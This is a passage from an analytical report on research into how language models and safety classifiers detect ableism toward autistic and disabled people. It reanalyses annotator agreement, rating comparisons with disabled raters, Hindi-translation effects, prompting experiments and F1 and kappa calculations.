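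Keyword reliance fits the errors with "aspie" and "normal" well but fits others badly. The models that misread "autism speak" lacked a fact, and OpenThinker, if its explanation is accurate, did not rely on the keyword but gave too much weight to the writer's distress. The models also cannot be reacting to any mention of autism, since nearly every AUTALIC sentence contains a word related to autism or disability and the average model in the follow-up flagged only about 40% of them.

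Much of the evidence also consists of the models' own explanations, which in *Beyond Keywords* had to be under five words long. An explanation that short can do little more than name a word or a theme, whatever led the model to its label. A better test would compare sentences that share a word but differ in meaning. AUTALIC contains 144 sentences found by searching for "aspie*", and researchers could check whether models flag the ableist ones more often than the rest. If models flag both at the same rate, they are probably responding to the word alone.

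### How far the annotators agreed

All of these scores depend on the human labels being right. On AUTALIC, the annotators' average Fleiss's kappa was 0.25, low even for this kind of task. The published figures are enough to estimate how the annotators' votes were split.

Since 14.2% of the labels were "ableist", two annotators labelling at random at that rate would agree 75.6% of the time. A kappa of 0.25 means that actual agreement was a quarter of the way from 75.6% to 100%, or about 81.7%. When three annotators split two to one on a sentence, two of the three pairs disagree, so a disagreement rate of 18.3% means that about 27% of the sentences, or 660, had a split vote. The following estimate combines this figure with the 1,023 "ableist" labels and the 242 sentences with an ableist majority.

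| Annotators who chose "ableist" | Sentences (estimated) | Reference label |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 60 | Ableist |
| 2 of 3 | 180 | Ableist |
| 1 of 3 | 480 | Not ableist |
| 0 of 3 | 1,680 | Not ableist |

About three-quarters of the sentences that AUTALIC counts as ableist had a dissenting annotator. Another 480 sentences, twice as many as had a majority for "ableist", had one vote for that label. A model that labelled all 480 as ableist would be marked wrong on each, even though one trained annotator had chosen the same label.

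Rizvi and colleagues looked at 100 of the sentences that caused the most disagreement and found medical language or stereotypes in 48 of them. Many of the others needed more context. One hard case was "Autism or ADHD or otherwise, you still have to learn basic etiquette." It can be read as ordinary advice, but one annotator objected to the expectation that autistic people learn neurotypical manners while neurotypical people do nothing in return.

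Restricting the panel to autistic people doesn't appear to resolve the disagreement. In the follow-up, kappa among the annotators with high AQ scores was only 0.208. For *Algorithmic Fragility*, two autistic adults independently labelled 100 sentences picked at random from AUTALIC and disagreed on 52. They could usually agree after discussing a sentence, which suggests that many of their first answers were not firm convictions. An early trial for AUTALIC also suggests that first answers may not be firm, since annotators who labelled sentences a second time agreed with their own earlier answers slightly less than would be expected by chance.

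### Changing the labels or the weights

Better instructions help somewhat. In *From Granular Grief to Binary Belief*, Rizvi, Morales-Flores and colleagues (2025) tested several labelling schemes on six annotators, four of them neurodivergent, using sentences from Twitter and Reddit. In the first round, the annotators labelled ableism as explicit, implicit or absent, and their agreement was −0.3, well below chance. It rose to 0.2 when they could also mark a sentence as unrelated. Separating "ableist" from "anti-autistic" brought little further improvement, partly because the annotators couldn't agree which label fit a general slur.

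By the end, the annotators preferred a choice between "anti-autistic" and "not anti-autistic", although they had expected finer categories to make the job easier. This two-way choice gave the highest agreement, at a moderate level. Asking which of two sentences was more ableist gave the lowest agreement and took twice as long. Each round used new sentences and followed a group discussion of the previous round, so practice and discussion may have helped as much as the simpler labels.

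Higher agreement doesn't necessarily make the labels more correct. Annotators can agree because they have learned the same rules, and some of this study's rules went well beyond the Center for Disability Rights definition it quotes. The guidelines classed calling autism a "disorder" as implicitly anti-autistic, along with the sentence "I am so proud of my autistic son for baking this cake." Both rules are defensible, since the first phrase treats autism as a defect and the second may imply low expectations. But a model that can define ableism could reasonably label these examples differently. Some of the supposed errors models make when they label medical language as neutral may be differences of this kind.

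The follow-up took a different approach and gave more weight to the annotators it had most reason to trust. Rizvi and colleagues rescaled the annotators' AQ, SATA and IAT results to run from 0 to 1, reversing the IAT so that less implicit bias gave a higher number. The average of the three was the annotator's trust score. Dividing it by the average for the team that labelled the same sentences gave a weight, W. A sentence's score is the weighted average of its labels, y, with 1 for ableist and 0 for not ableist:

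score = sum of (W × y) / sum of W

Suppose three annotators have trust scores of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. Dividing each score by the average, 0.5, gives weights of 1.6, 1.0 and 0.4. If only the first annotator calls a sentence ableist, its score is 1.6 / 3 = 0.53, which is above the cut-off of 0.5, so one person outvotes two. If the trust scores are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the same vote gives 1.4 / 3 = 0.47 and the majority wins. One annotator can outvote the other two only with a trust score higher than the other two's combined.

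Unsurprisingly, weighting changed little, lowering the models' average kappa by 0.012. Rizvi and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign that the labels became stricter once implicitly biased annotators counted for less. They also tried other weights on 23 of the combinations. Using the SATA alone raised kappa by 0.006, because the annotators who were most openly accepting of autistic people tended to call fewer sentences ableist. Using the AQ alone made no significant difference, which is not very surprising, since the AQ measures autistic traits and not prejudice.

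The choice of weights hardly affected which models and prompts did best. Results under any two weighting schemes had a correlation of at least 0.94. This is good evidence that the low scores don't depend on one way of counting the nine annotators' votes, but it can't show whether a larger or different group would have voted the same way.

### What low agreement with the labels can mean

When people agree this little, how well another person would do is a fairer standard than a perfect score. A tenth annotator, similar to the other nine, who labelled all of AUTALIC would have an estimated precision of about 0.32 and recall of about 0.44 against the majority labels. These figures depend on how opinion varies from sentence to sentence, but a standard assumption (a beta distribution, fitted to the share of "ableist" labels and the kappa of 0.25) gives a reasonable estimate.

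| | F1 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Tenth annotator (estimated) | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Five smaller models | 0.21 to 0.24 | – |

By this rough estimate, GPT-4o matched the labels about as well as another trained student would have. Rizvi and colleagues concluded from the same results that language models are unreliable annotators, but GPT-4o was not obviously less reliable here than the people it was compared with. Similarly, Smith and colleagues found that disabled participants agreed about equally with GPT-4o's annotations and with human ones. The smaller models did much worse than the estimate for another trained student, so disagreement among the annotators can't fully explain their poor results.

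Disagreement about particular sentences also can't explain why the models flag so many. The annotators chose "ableist" 14% of the time, and a new annotator who disagreed with them only in that way would flag about the same share. GPT-4o flagged about 25%, the average combination in the follow-up about 40%, and Gemma-2 about 83%. This excess is a real difference between models and annotators, but whether it is a fault depends partly on the purpose, because the AUTALIC annotators deliberately gave writers the benefit of the doubt and nobody told the models to do the same.

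Missed sentences are harder to interpret. Most sentences labelled ableist were judged so by only two of the three annotators, so a model that labels one of these as not ableist matches the judgement of a trained annotator. A miss is much stronger evidence of an error when all three annotators agreed.

AUTALIC includes each annotator's labels, so researchers could score models only on the sentences where all three annotators agreed, roughly 60 labelled ableist and 1,680 labelled not ableist. With 60 ableist sentences, measured recall would be uncertain by 10 percentage points or more in either direction. The other 1,680 would give a precise measure of how often models flag sentences that no annotator considered ableist.

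## Models' ratings compared with those of disabled people

Studies of disability in general have mostly asked models to rate comments on a scale and compared the ratings with those of many disabled people instead of a small trained panel. Large commercial models do much better on these tests than the AUTALIC scores suggest. In the main study, two of four models gave ableist comments about the same average ableism rating as disabled people did. But ratings were lower when models were asked how toxic the comments were, and a later study found lower ratings for comments in Hindi.

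### The 200 comments and their raters

Phutane and colleagues added 25 non-ableist comments to their 175 ableist ones. Some of the 25, such as "Reddit is so toxic sometimes!", had nothing to do with disability. In others, disabled people described their own lives, for instance by mentioning a heart condition that prevents them from wearing a mask.

GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 rated every comment from 1 to 10 for toxicity and for ableism, and explained the ableism rating. The researchers averaged the scores over 20 trials, varying the order of the comments and the wording of the prompt. They also had 130 disabled and 60 non-disabled people rate up to ten comments each. The instructions for both models and people described a disabled person reading the comment on social media. This context helps raters judge a comment like "It's survival of the fittest", which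 otherwise has no obvious link to disability.

The study also covered three toxicity classifiers: Perspective, Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety and OpenAI's Moderation API. None of them returns a score for ableism. Each returns scores for several kinds of harm, such as profanity or threats, and the researchers used the highest.

These are the mean ratings.

| | Toxicity: ableist comments | Toxicity: non-ableist comments | Ableism: ableist comments | Ableism: non-ableist comments |
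|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled people | 7.07 | 2.55 | 7.15 | 2.23 |
| Non-disabled people | 6.01 | 2.44 | 6.19 | 2.25 |
| GPT-4 | 6.28 | 2.97 | 7.73 | 2.61 |
| Llama | 6.91 | 3.06 | 7.34 | 3.21 |
| Claude | 6.50 | 2.53 | 8.23 | 3.62 |
| Gemini | 5.32 | 1.92 | 5.49 | 1.78 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 4.03 | 2.21 | – | – |
| Azure | 3.39 | 1.34 | – | – |
| Perspective | 3.34 | 1.90 | – | – |

The paper's running text gives lower means for the classifiers, including 2.60 for Perspective instead of 3.34. These are probably the same results on a scale of 0 to 10 rather than 1 to 10, since 1 + 0.9 × 2.60 = 3.34.

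### Ratings for ableism

On the ableist comments, Llama and GPT-4 came closer to the disabled raters than non-disabled people did. Claude rated the comments too high and Gemini too low. The paper's appendix marks GPT-4's small difference from disabled people as highly significant, but the test statistic printed beside it (Z = 2.23) corresponds to a p-value of about 0.03. That is weak evidence of a real difference, because it is one of 15 comparisons.

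Claude and Llama also rated the non-ableist comments significantly higher than disabled people did. The comment explaining that a word for people with dwarfism is a slur got 6.6 from Claude and 6.0 from Llama, compared with 1.33 from disabled raters.

A model's average rating can match the raters' average even when they disagree about particular comments. If people give two comments 9 and 5, and a model gives them 5 and 9, both average 7. A rank correlation would detect this because it measures how closely two sets of ratings agree on the order of the comments (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). Phutane and colleagues reported correlations with disabled raters only for toxicity. On the ableist comments, these ran from 0.36 for GPT-4 to 0.51 for Gemini, so Gemini came closest to the raters' order even though it gave the lowest ratings. A moderator could correct for low ratings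 by lowering the threshold for flagging, but could not easily correct a bad ordering.

### Ratings for toxicity

Of the four language models, all except Llama rated the ableist comments as significantly less toxic than disabled people did. Disabled people's average ratings for toxicity (7.07) and ableism (7.15) were nearly the same. Claude averaged 6.50 for toxicity and 8.23 for ableism, so it evidently rated many comments as quite ableist but only moderately toxic.

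The language models' lower toxicity ratings came from implicitly ableist comments. On explicit comments, their ratings did not differ notably from those of disabled people. Disabled people rated the comment calling autism a gift 9.67 for toxicity, while GPT-4 rated it 3.80. Disabled people rated the compliment on a blind person's fashion sense 8.40, while Gemini rated it 2.60.

This result matters for moderation, where "toxic" is a common test, but it isn't good evidence that the models failed to recognise ableism. A model can recognise that a compliment is patronising without calling it toxic, since the word usually suggests hostility. Non-disabled people's average toxicity rating was 6.01, lower than the averages for GPT-4, Claude and Llama.

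The classifiers did much worse, and Perspective and Azure underrated even explicit ableism. Perspective's score estimates how likely a reader is to find a comment toxic, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean "mildly toxic". But it also ordered the comments poorly, with a correlation of 0.36. Azure and OpenAI Moderation reached 0.56 and 0.57, higher than any of the language models. However, the classifiers' correlations may cover all 200 comments, and including the 25 non-ableist ones would make a high correlation easier to get.

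### Definitions for people but not for models

Phutane and colleagues gave the human raters definitions of both terms but left them out of the models' prompt to see how the models performed by default. The definition of toxicity was close to Perspective's, which covers comments so rude or unreasonable that they would probably make people leave a conversation. Disabled raters could judge from experience whether a pitying remark would make them leave, but the prompt didn't tell the models to rate toxicity by that standard.

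The comparison is therefore between people applying a stated definition and models applying their own notion of ableism. When a model's ratings differ from the people's, its notion may be different, or it may be applying the same notion badly. The study can't show which, so Gemini's low ratings can't be taken as an example of a model failing to apply a definition it can state. Agreement is easier to interpret. Even without the definition, GPT-4's and Llama's ratings were at about the same level as the people's, which suggests that their default notion of ableism was not far from the raters'.

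A definition might not have removed the remaining differences. Non-disabled participants had the same definitions as disabled participants but still rated the ableist comments almost one point lower for ableism.

### How the explanations failed

Another 40 disabled people assessed 100 explanations that the models gave for 25 comments. They appreciated that the models identified common kinds of ableism, and they had no clear favourite among the four models. Their main complaints were that the explanations were generic, contained wrong assumptions and sounded judgmental.

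One comment in the set is "You can't have light-sensitive migraines if you're blind." In Claude's explanation, the comment showed "a fundamental misunderstanding of disability" by treating disabilities as mutually exclusive or all alike. A disabled participant identified the actual mistake, the belief that blind people see nothing at all. Many legally blind people have partial sight.

Claude's explanation is correct, because the commenter does assume that blindness rules out this kind of migraine. But Claude doesn't say why the assumption is false, so the explanation wouldn't help a reader who shared it. It is also general enough to fit a comment telling a deaf person that they can't also be autistic.

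Participants objected to other explanations for misinterpreting a comment. Gemini said that "You should learn to be happy for other people" reinforced the idea that disabled people are selfish or ungrateful. A participant replied that the harm lay in oversimplifying disabled people's emotional struggles and making them responsible for "learning" happiness. Both readings seem possible from the comment alone. A participant also objected to Gemini's explanation of an intrusive question about someone's reproductive system, saying that disabled people can have sex and children. Gemini had attributed the opposite view to the commenter, so the participant may have been objecting to that view rather than to Gemini's explanation.

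Participants complained that the models' tone was sometimes too harsh and sometimes too gentle. Gemini called a prayer for God to take away someone's wheelchair "extremely malicious", whereas a disabled participant thought that people who say such things just don't realise why someone might need a wheelchair permanently. Llama's responses were gentler and often began by noting that a comment might be well-intentioned, which also annoyed participants. One pointed out that a condescending comment is ableist whatever the speaker meant.

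A good explanation is some evidence that a model recognises ableism, but only if it is specific to the comment. The prompt asked each model why the comment was or wasn't ableist, and a model that has answered "ableist" can always add that the comment perpetuates stigma. Researchers could test for specificity by asking readers to match each explanation to its comment. Even specific explanations would not be enough, because a model must also avoid labelling harmless sentences ableist, and a fluent model can usually find a way to criticise them.

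A poor explanation is only weak evidence that a model failed to recognise ableism. Claude gave the ableist comments the highest ableism ratings in the study, so it had not overlooked them. The models' explanations also had less room for detail, averaging 12 words for GPT-4 and 17 for Claude, compared with 35 for disabled people.

### Western and Indian models

A follow-up study, *Disability Across Cultures* (Phutane and Vashistha, 2025), translated 100 of the comments, 85 of them ableist, into formal and casual Hindi. The two Hindi versions differ mainly in the word for "you". Four American and four Indian models rated all 300 texts from 0 to 10, with five trials each. The human raters were 130 disabled people in the United States and 45 in India, and each comment got three to five assessments. These are the ableism ratings for the English versions.

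| | Ableist comments | Non-ableist comments | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled people, US | 6.47 | 1.12 | 5.35 |
| Disabled people, India | 6.97 | 2.43 | 4.54 |
| GPT-4o | 8.98 | 0.78 | 8.20 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8.32 | 0.87 | 7.45 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9.32 | 2.00 | 7.32 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.61 | 0.70 | 6.91 |
| Krutrim 2 | 6.37 | 0.13 | 6.24 |
| Nanda 10B | 7.04 | 2.29 | 4.75 |
| Gajendra | 6.98 | 3.91 | 3.07 |
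| Airavata | 4.01 | 1.18 | 2.83 |

Gemini gave the lowest ratings of the four American models in the earlier study, but a newer version gave the highest in this one. The finding that Gemini underrates ableism therefore did not hold for the newer version. The toxicity result also reversed, with all four American models now rating the ableist comments as more toxic (7.06 to 8.34) than disabled Americans did (6.55).

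Phutane and Vashistha conclude that the American models overestimate ableist harm and so risk censoring legitimate speech about disability. The table gives only limited support for the claim about censorship. The American models rated ableist comments higher than people did, but all four rated the non-ableist comments lower than disabled Indians did, and three rated them lower than disabled Americans did. They separated the two kinds of comment more sharply than either group of people did. Only 15 comments were non-ableist, though, so this is weak evidence about harder cases.

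The Indian models' lower ratings may be due more to model size than to culture. Nanda has 10 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 has 70 billion. Nanda, Gajendra and Airavata are also adapted from Meta's Llama models, so they were not built from Indian text alone. Some of their explanations agreed with the ableist comment. One from Gajendra supported a comment that called autism a different ability and denied that it was a disability, on the grounds that autism is a variation in neurology. Most autistic adults accept "difference" as a description, but most also accept "disability".

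The American models gave lower ableism ratings in Hindi than in English, although the instructions stayed in English. GPT-4o rated the compliment on a blind person's fashion sense 7.67 for ableism in English and 2.67 in formal Hindi, where it called the comment a disguised compliment. Llama's rating fell from 6.00 to 1.33. Disabled Indians rated the comments about the same overall in both languages, so the translations probably kept most of the meaning.

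This is some of the best evidence that a model can have the relevant concept and still fail to use it. GPT-4o could explain in English why the compliment was patronising, and it needed the same idea in Hindi. Not every drop is such clear evidence. "What is wrong with you?" was translated into a Hindi question that can also mean "What is your trouble?", which is milder, especially in its polite form. Phutane and Vashistha also write that all the models were more tolerant in Hindi, but their tests found no significant difference for Nanda.

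Politeness affected people and models differently. Disabled Indians who read "Why don't you get better glasses?" in casual Hindi pictured a close friend asking, but they found the formal version insulting. Several models, including Llama and Claude, tended to rate casual versions as more harmful, as if informality were a sign of disrespect.

Disabled raters in the United States and India also disagreed with each other. "It's amazing how positive you are!" averaged 5.28 for ableism in the United States and 1.63 in India, where raters often took such remarks as sincere encouragement. Indians rated "Are you sure your partner loves you?" much higher (8.13) than Americans did (0.67). Indians described the fear of being a burden, while Americans thought the question was rude but not ableist, because anyone might hear it. The American models' ratings of encouraging comments were generally closer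 to those of the American raters. For example, the models averaged 6.18 for a comment about attending a "motivating" charity event for someone's disability, which Americans rated 5.78 and Indians 2.8.

### Annotations by GPT-4o and by disabled people

Smith and colleagues used short stories instead of comments. GPT-4o wrote seven, each about a person with a different disability doing a job or task. The researchers kept generating stories until at least two of three pilot readers with that disability found ableism in them. Then 110 disabled people, all with a degree and some training on diversity or disability, marked ableist phrases, explained them and suggested corrections.

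The researchers merged these responses into one human annotation per story, keeping any phrase that at least two people had marked for similar reasons. GPT-4o drafted summaries of the explanations and corrections, and the researchers edited these summaries line by line against the originals. GPT-4o also produced its own annotation of each story. Just over 100 other disabled people rated both versions, believing both came from AI.

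Average agreement was 72.3% for both GPT-4o and the human annotation. Overall, 43.9% of participants preferred GPT-4o, 23.4% preferred the human annotation and 32.7% had no preference. Participants complained that the human annotation was wordy and that its corrections sometimes contradicted its explanations. The human annotation merged several people's answers, which could easily cause such contradictions, so the preference doesn't show that GPT-4o would do better than an individual disabled annotator.

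The 72.3% also resembles precision rather than accuracy, because participants rated only the sentences that an annotator had flagged. It does not measure recall, so if both annotators missed the same ableist sentence, the results would not show it. GPT-4o was told to highlight "every single phrase or concept that is explicitly or subtly ableist" in stories that the researchers had chosen because they contained ableism, so it never had to decide whether a story was ableist.

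Participants also saw the explanations before the study ended, and some changed their minds. One autistic participant didn't think the story was ableist at first, but came to agree with some of the AI's notes. This suggests that GPT-4o's explanations can teach people about ableism, but it makes agreement weaker evidence that GPT-4o had found what disabled readers would have found by themselves. On identification, the step closest to recognition, the human annotation did slightly better in six of the seven surveys, although the overall difference was not significant.

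### Disagreement among disabled raters

The annotators in the story study often disagreed about which sentences were ableist. Their agreement (Fleiss's kappa) ranged from 0.175 for the story about reduced mobility to 0.396 for the one about intellectual or learning disability, and was 0.180 for the one about autism. Although they had the relevant disability, some training and a shared definition, they agreed about as little as the AUTALIC annotators.

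Pity seems especially hard to agree on. In *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026), four people with experience of disability judged 525 chatbot responses to questions about disability, two to each response. The pairs disagreed on 27% of the responses. Average kappa was 0.31 overall but only 0.09 for pity and glorification, barely better than chance. When the four rated the prompts for harm, each gave the highest ratings to categories connected with their own disability.

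The average rating from disabled people is still the best available standard for many purposes, but it can hide disagreement among them. If half the raters give a compliment 9 and the other half give it 2, the average is 5.5. A model that answers 5 or 6 then appears to agree closely with disabled people, although none of them chose either rating.

### Why the autism scores are so much lower

GPT-4o had an F1 of only 0.36 on AUTALIC, and smaller models did worse. Part of the contrast comes from the share of ableist items, which was 87.5% in the set of 200 comments and 10% in AUTALIC. On AUTALIC, GPT-4o caught 61% of the ableist sentences and flagged about 21% of the others. With exactly the same error rates on the 200 comments, it would catch 107 of the 175 ableist ones and flag 5 of the other 25:

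precision = 107 / 112 = 0.96

F1 = 2 × 0.96 × 0.61 / (0.96 + 0.61) = 0.75

That is about double its AUTALIC score, and a program that flagged all 200 comments would score even higher, at 0.93.

The share of ableist items can't explain everything, however, because GPT-4 Turbo separated the ableist comments from the others well. If its ratings follow a bell curve with the published means and standard deviations, flagging every comment it rated above 5.5 for ableism would catch about 93% of the ableist comments and wrongly flag fewer than 1% of the rest. The true rate of false alarms could be higher, since there were only 25 non-ableist comments. But even at 5%, precision would be about 0.67 if 10% of the items were ableist, compared with GPT-4o's 0.25 on AUTALIC.

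The comments must therefore have been easier to judge than the AUTALIC sentences. Most of the ableist ones had been included because a disabled person had objected to them, and the prompt made clear that the reader was disabled. AUTALIC's sentences come from ordinary conversation, much of it in forums about autism, where the writer may be autistic, joking or quoting someone else. Few of the 25 non-ableist comments seem to have been hard to judge for reasons like these. The one about the dwarfism slur was, and Claude and Llama got it badly wrong.

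The answer format also affects how closely models appear to match people. A model that rates a doubtful comment 5 when people average 6 has nearly matched them. Rizvi and colleagues required a 0 or a 1, so a model had to choose one even for a doubtful comment, and a wrong choice counted as a complete error. Averaging also reduces noise, and Phutane and colleagues compared a model's mean rating over 20 trials with the mean rating of several people, while most AUTALIC scores compare single answers with a vote of three people.

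Model size accounts for some of the rest. Most of the models tested on AUTALIC have 20 billion parameters or fewer. GPT-4o, which is much larger, agreed with the labels about as well as another trained student probably would have. But large models do not do well on every kind of material. Halevy, Wenzel and colleagues (2026), in *Common Sense or Ableism?*, tested GPT-5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B on 900 questions from standard tests of common sense. They counted a question as ableist if its official answer would be very unlikely for a disabled person. For a question about what a light breakfast before work would avoid, the official answer is a "full stomach", although someone with long COVID might be more concerned about indigestion.

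Disabled annotators flagged about 15% of the questions as ableist. The models mostly missed these, whereas they over-flagged on AUTALIC. Their best balanced accuracy was 0.59, from GPT-5 on questions about physical tasks and vision. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of ableist and non-ableist items judged correctly, and 0.5 is chance.

The labels partly explain these results. On those questions, the annotators with impaired vision agreed with one another no better than chance, so the 0.59 means very little. The definition is also unusual, since a question can assume that someone has no disability without devaluing disabled people. But on one of the three tests, the autistic annotators reached a kappa of 0.29, slightly above the AUTALIC average, and all three models still scored between 0.48 and 0.53.

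## Experiments that supply a definition, examples or reasoning steps

If a model misjudges sentences because it doesn't know what ableism is, putting a definition in its prompt should help. If it knows the definition but fails to apply it, instructions on how to work through a sentence might help more than repeating the definition. Researchers have tried definitions, labelled examples, reasoning steps, personas and further training on sentences about autism. The prompts have mostly made little difference, but few of the experiments could distinguish between these two explanations.

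If a definition doesn't improve a model's scores, the model may have already learned it or may not be using it, or the definition may be too vague to settle the cases. An improvement also may not come from the definition's content, because small models flag far too many AUTALIC sentences, and any added text that makes them flag fewer could raise their scores. A good experiment therefore needs a condition with no added text, and preferably another with irrelevant text.

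### The annotators' orientation text

In the July 2025 version of the AUTALIC paper, Rizvi and colleagues asked four models about each sentence, first with the question alone and then with definitions and examples from the annotators' orientation session. The orientation text describes anti-autistic ableism as discrimination and devaluation based on neuronormative standards. It also explains benevolent ableism, which seems supportive but treats autistic people as lesser, and it includes "At least I am not autistic" as an example. These are the F1 scores without and with the added text.

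| Model | "Ableist toward people with autism" | "Ableist toward autistic people" | "Anti-autistic" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 | 0.23 → 0.25 | 0.19 → 0.24 | 0.33 → 0.34 |
| Mistral | 0.28 → 0.31 | 0.27 → 0.24 | 0.34 → 0.34 |
| Llama-3 | 0.09 → 0.14 | 0.10 → 0.14 | 0.15 → 0.11 |
| DeepSeek | 0.58 → 0.55 | 0.57 → 0.56 | 0.59 → 0.55 |

The average score over all 12 comparisons barely changed, from 0.310 to 0.314. Rizvi and colleagues report relative improvements of 22.96% for Llama-3 and 12.68% for Gemma-2, but the average absolute gains were only about 0.02 and 0.03. The reported figures average the percentage changes for the three wordings, in which Llama-3's rise from 0.09 to 0.14 counts as a 56% improvement, although 0.14 is still a very poor score.

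The added text combined a definition with examples, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The published orientation text also lacks some rules the annotators followed, such as the exception for people who use medical terms about themselves. A model could therefore have applied everything in the text and still disagreed with the labels.

### What the F1 scores measure

Rizvi and colleagues don't say how they calculated F1, which makes the scores hard to interpret. F1 can measure performance on the ableist sentences alone, as it does elsewhere in this report. Researchers also calculate an F1 for the harmless sentences and average the two, either equally (macro F1) or in proportion to the number of sentences of each kind (weighted F1). The choice greatly affects the score when only 10% of a dataset's sentences are ableist.

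| | F1 for ableist sentences | Macro F1 | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that flags everything | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Program that flags nothing | 0 | 0.47 | 0.85 |

DeepSeek's 0.58 is probably not an F1 for ableist sentences alone, because that would imply a kappa above 0.5 against the majority labels, and the paper reports an agreement of only 0.11 between DeepSeek and the annotators. A macro F1 would fit better, and it would also fit Llama-3's 0.09, which is what a program that flagged every sentence would get. If these are macro scores, much of the difference between the models may come from how often they flag sentences as ableist.

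The same problem affects the paper's most impressive result. Rizvi and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT, an older Google language model that can learn to classify text but can't hold a conversation. Fine-tuning means training a model further on examples of the task. They trained BERT on 80% of AUTALIC and tested it on the rest, and its F1 rose from 0.43 to 0.90.

The 0.43 isn't a useful baseline, because the part of BERT that assigns labels to sentences normally contains random numbers before fine-tuning. Its labels at that stage don't show whether it can recognise ableism.

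The 0.90 is also unlikely to be an F1 for ableist sentences. About 48 of the roughly 480 test sentences were ableist, so an F1 of 0.90 on those would allow at most 11 false positives among the other 432, or 2.5%. But Rizvi and colleagues warn that the fine-tuned BERT had a high false positive rate, though elsewhere they credit fine-tuning with reducing false positives. An F1 of 0.90 would also mean that BERT predicted the majority vote far better than another trained annotator, whose estimated F1 is 0.37.

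A weighted F1 of 0.90 is much more plausible but less impressive, because a program that flags nothing gets 0.85. The paper's simplest classifier, a logistic regression on word counts, scored 0.20. That looks like an F1 for ableist sentences only, since a classifier trained on mostly harmless sentences would rarely flag enough sentences to get a macro or weighted F1 that low. The published results may therefore mix different kinds of F1. Fine-tuning may well improve recognition, but these figures don't show by how much.

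### Statements about autism, reasoning steps and labelled examples

Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues (2026), in *Annotator Positionality as Signal*, compared seven prompts on eight models. These are the averages for each prompt.

| What the prompt adds | Kappa | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Three statements about autism | 0.155 | 0.273 |
| Three reasoning steps | 0.161 | 0.273 |
| 283 examples, labelled by annotators with high AQ scores | 0.103 | 0.215 |
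| 283 examples, labelled by annotators with low AQ scores | 0.099 | 0.211 |
| Autistic persona, asked about "anti-autistic" sentences | 0.094 | 0.222 |
| Autistic persona, asked about ableism "toward autistic people" | 0.109 | 0.235 |
| Persona "with autism", asked about ableism "toward people with autism" | 0.105 | 0.230 |

The prompt with three statements, which the researchers call "definition-based", tells the model to view autism as a valid difference, to avoid viewing it as a tragedy, disease or deficit, and to be aware of biases among disabled people, such as Aspie supremacy. It doesn't define ableism. It also wrongly describes Aspie supremacy as a belief in the superiority of people with Asperger's or "low-functioning autism", when the belief favours people regarded as high-functioning.

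All seven prompts add some aid to the question, so the study can show how the aids compare with one another but not whether any of them helped. The prompt closest to a plain question asks about "anti-autistic" sentences and tells the model "You are an autistic person". The prompt with three statements uses the same term but has the statements instead of the persona. Kappa was 0.061 lower with the persona, which could mean that the statements helped or that the persona made the answers worse.

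In the reasoning steps, the model had to work out whether the speaker was an insider and look for sarcasm or reclaimed terms, then check whether charged words were used to attack anyone, and finally assess the harm regardless of intent. This is a form of chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model works through a problem before answering. Compared with the three statements, the steps raised kappa by 0.050 for GPT-OSS Safeguard and 0.025 for Starling. DeepSeek-R1, Llama Guard and Gemma 3 did no better or slightly worse. Llama Guard returns only a verdict, so it was unlikely to benefit from the steps.

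The steps did seem to change the models' explanations. With the three statements, 25% of the explanations excused a sentence by saying it wasn't mainly about autism, compared with none with the steps. But the share that reasoned explicitly about the speaker rose only from 0% to 13%, although the prompt asked for it. Rizvi and colleagues conclude that the steps replaced one kind of error with another more than they improved the reasoning.

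That conclusion is based on very few explanations. The analysts read 92 outputs in all, one or two for each combination of model and prompt. With eight models, the 25% represents about two to four explanations and the 13% one or two. The prompt also asked for brief explanations, so a model could have considered the speaker without saying so. The last step, judging harm regardless of intent, may have counteracted the other steps, because AUTALIC's annotators often excused a sentence based on what the writer meant.

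Most models did worse with the labelled examples than with the three statements. Starling's kappa fell by 0.151 and Llama Guard's by 0.090. Prompt length may be part of the reason, because Starling accepts at most 8,192 tokens (words or pieces of words) and 283 labelled sentences might approach or exceed that limit. But Llama Guard and GPT-OSS accept up to 131,072 tokens, and their scores also fell.

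The two sets of examples were meant to teach different points of view, but the average kappas they produced differed by only 0.004. Either the models learned little from the labels or the two groups of annotators had labelled most of the examples alike. In *Beyond Keywords*, Rizvi and colleagues had also found little benefit from examples, though it is unclear whether the models received them.

Personas scored slightly higher than examples on F1 and about the same on kappa, but lower than the three statements on both. This isn't very surprising, because telling a model that it is autistic gives it no information about how autistic people judge sentences. For sexism, *When in Doubt, Consult* (2025) compared a plain question with persona prompts on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and found modest but consistent gains. The gains were larger for "Normal Person" and "Legal Studies Expert"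 than for "Sexism Victim", which suggests that personas don't work by giving a model access to the experience of the people affected.

### Why the safety classifiers scored higher

The follow-up's two safety classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and GPT-OSS Safeguard, had the highest average kappas, at 0.236 and 0.175. The other six ranged from 0.013 to 0.145. Rizvi and colleagues suggest that safety training made the two more sensitive to harm involving disability. They also suspect that Llama Guard flags nearly everything and that this explains some of its agreement with annotators.

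Llama Guard's scores don't fit the suspicion that it flagged nearly everything. A model that did so would have a kappa close to 0 against the reference labels. With 13% of sentences labelled ableist, Llama Guard's average F1 of 0.300 and kappa of 0.236 imply that it flagged only about 6%. The same calculation gives about 12% for GPT-OSS. These are the estimated results for 1,000 sentences, 130 of them ableist.

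| | Sentences flagged | Correct flags | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 62 | 29 | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard | 122 | 35 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Average of all 56 combinations | 399 | 69 | 0.17 | 0.53 |

For Llama Guard, the estimate can be checked as follows:

F1 = 2 × 29 / (62 + 130) = 0.30

kappa = (0.866 − 0.824) / (1 − 0.824) = 0.24

The estimates are rough because they come from averages over seven prompts, but another published figure supports them. Recall exceeded precision in 51 of the 56 combinations of model and prompt, and the five exceptions may well be Llama Guard's.

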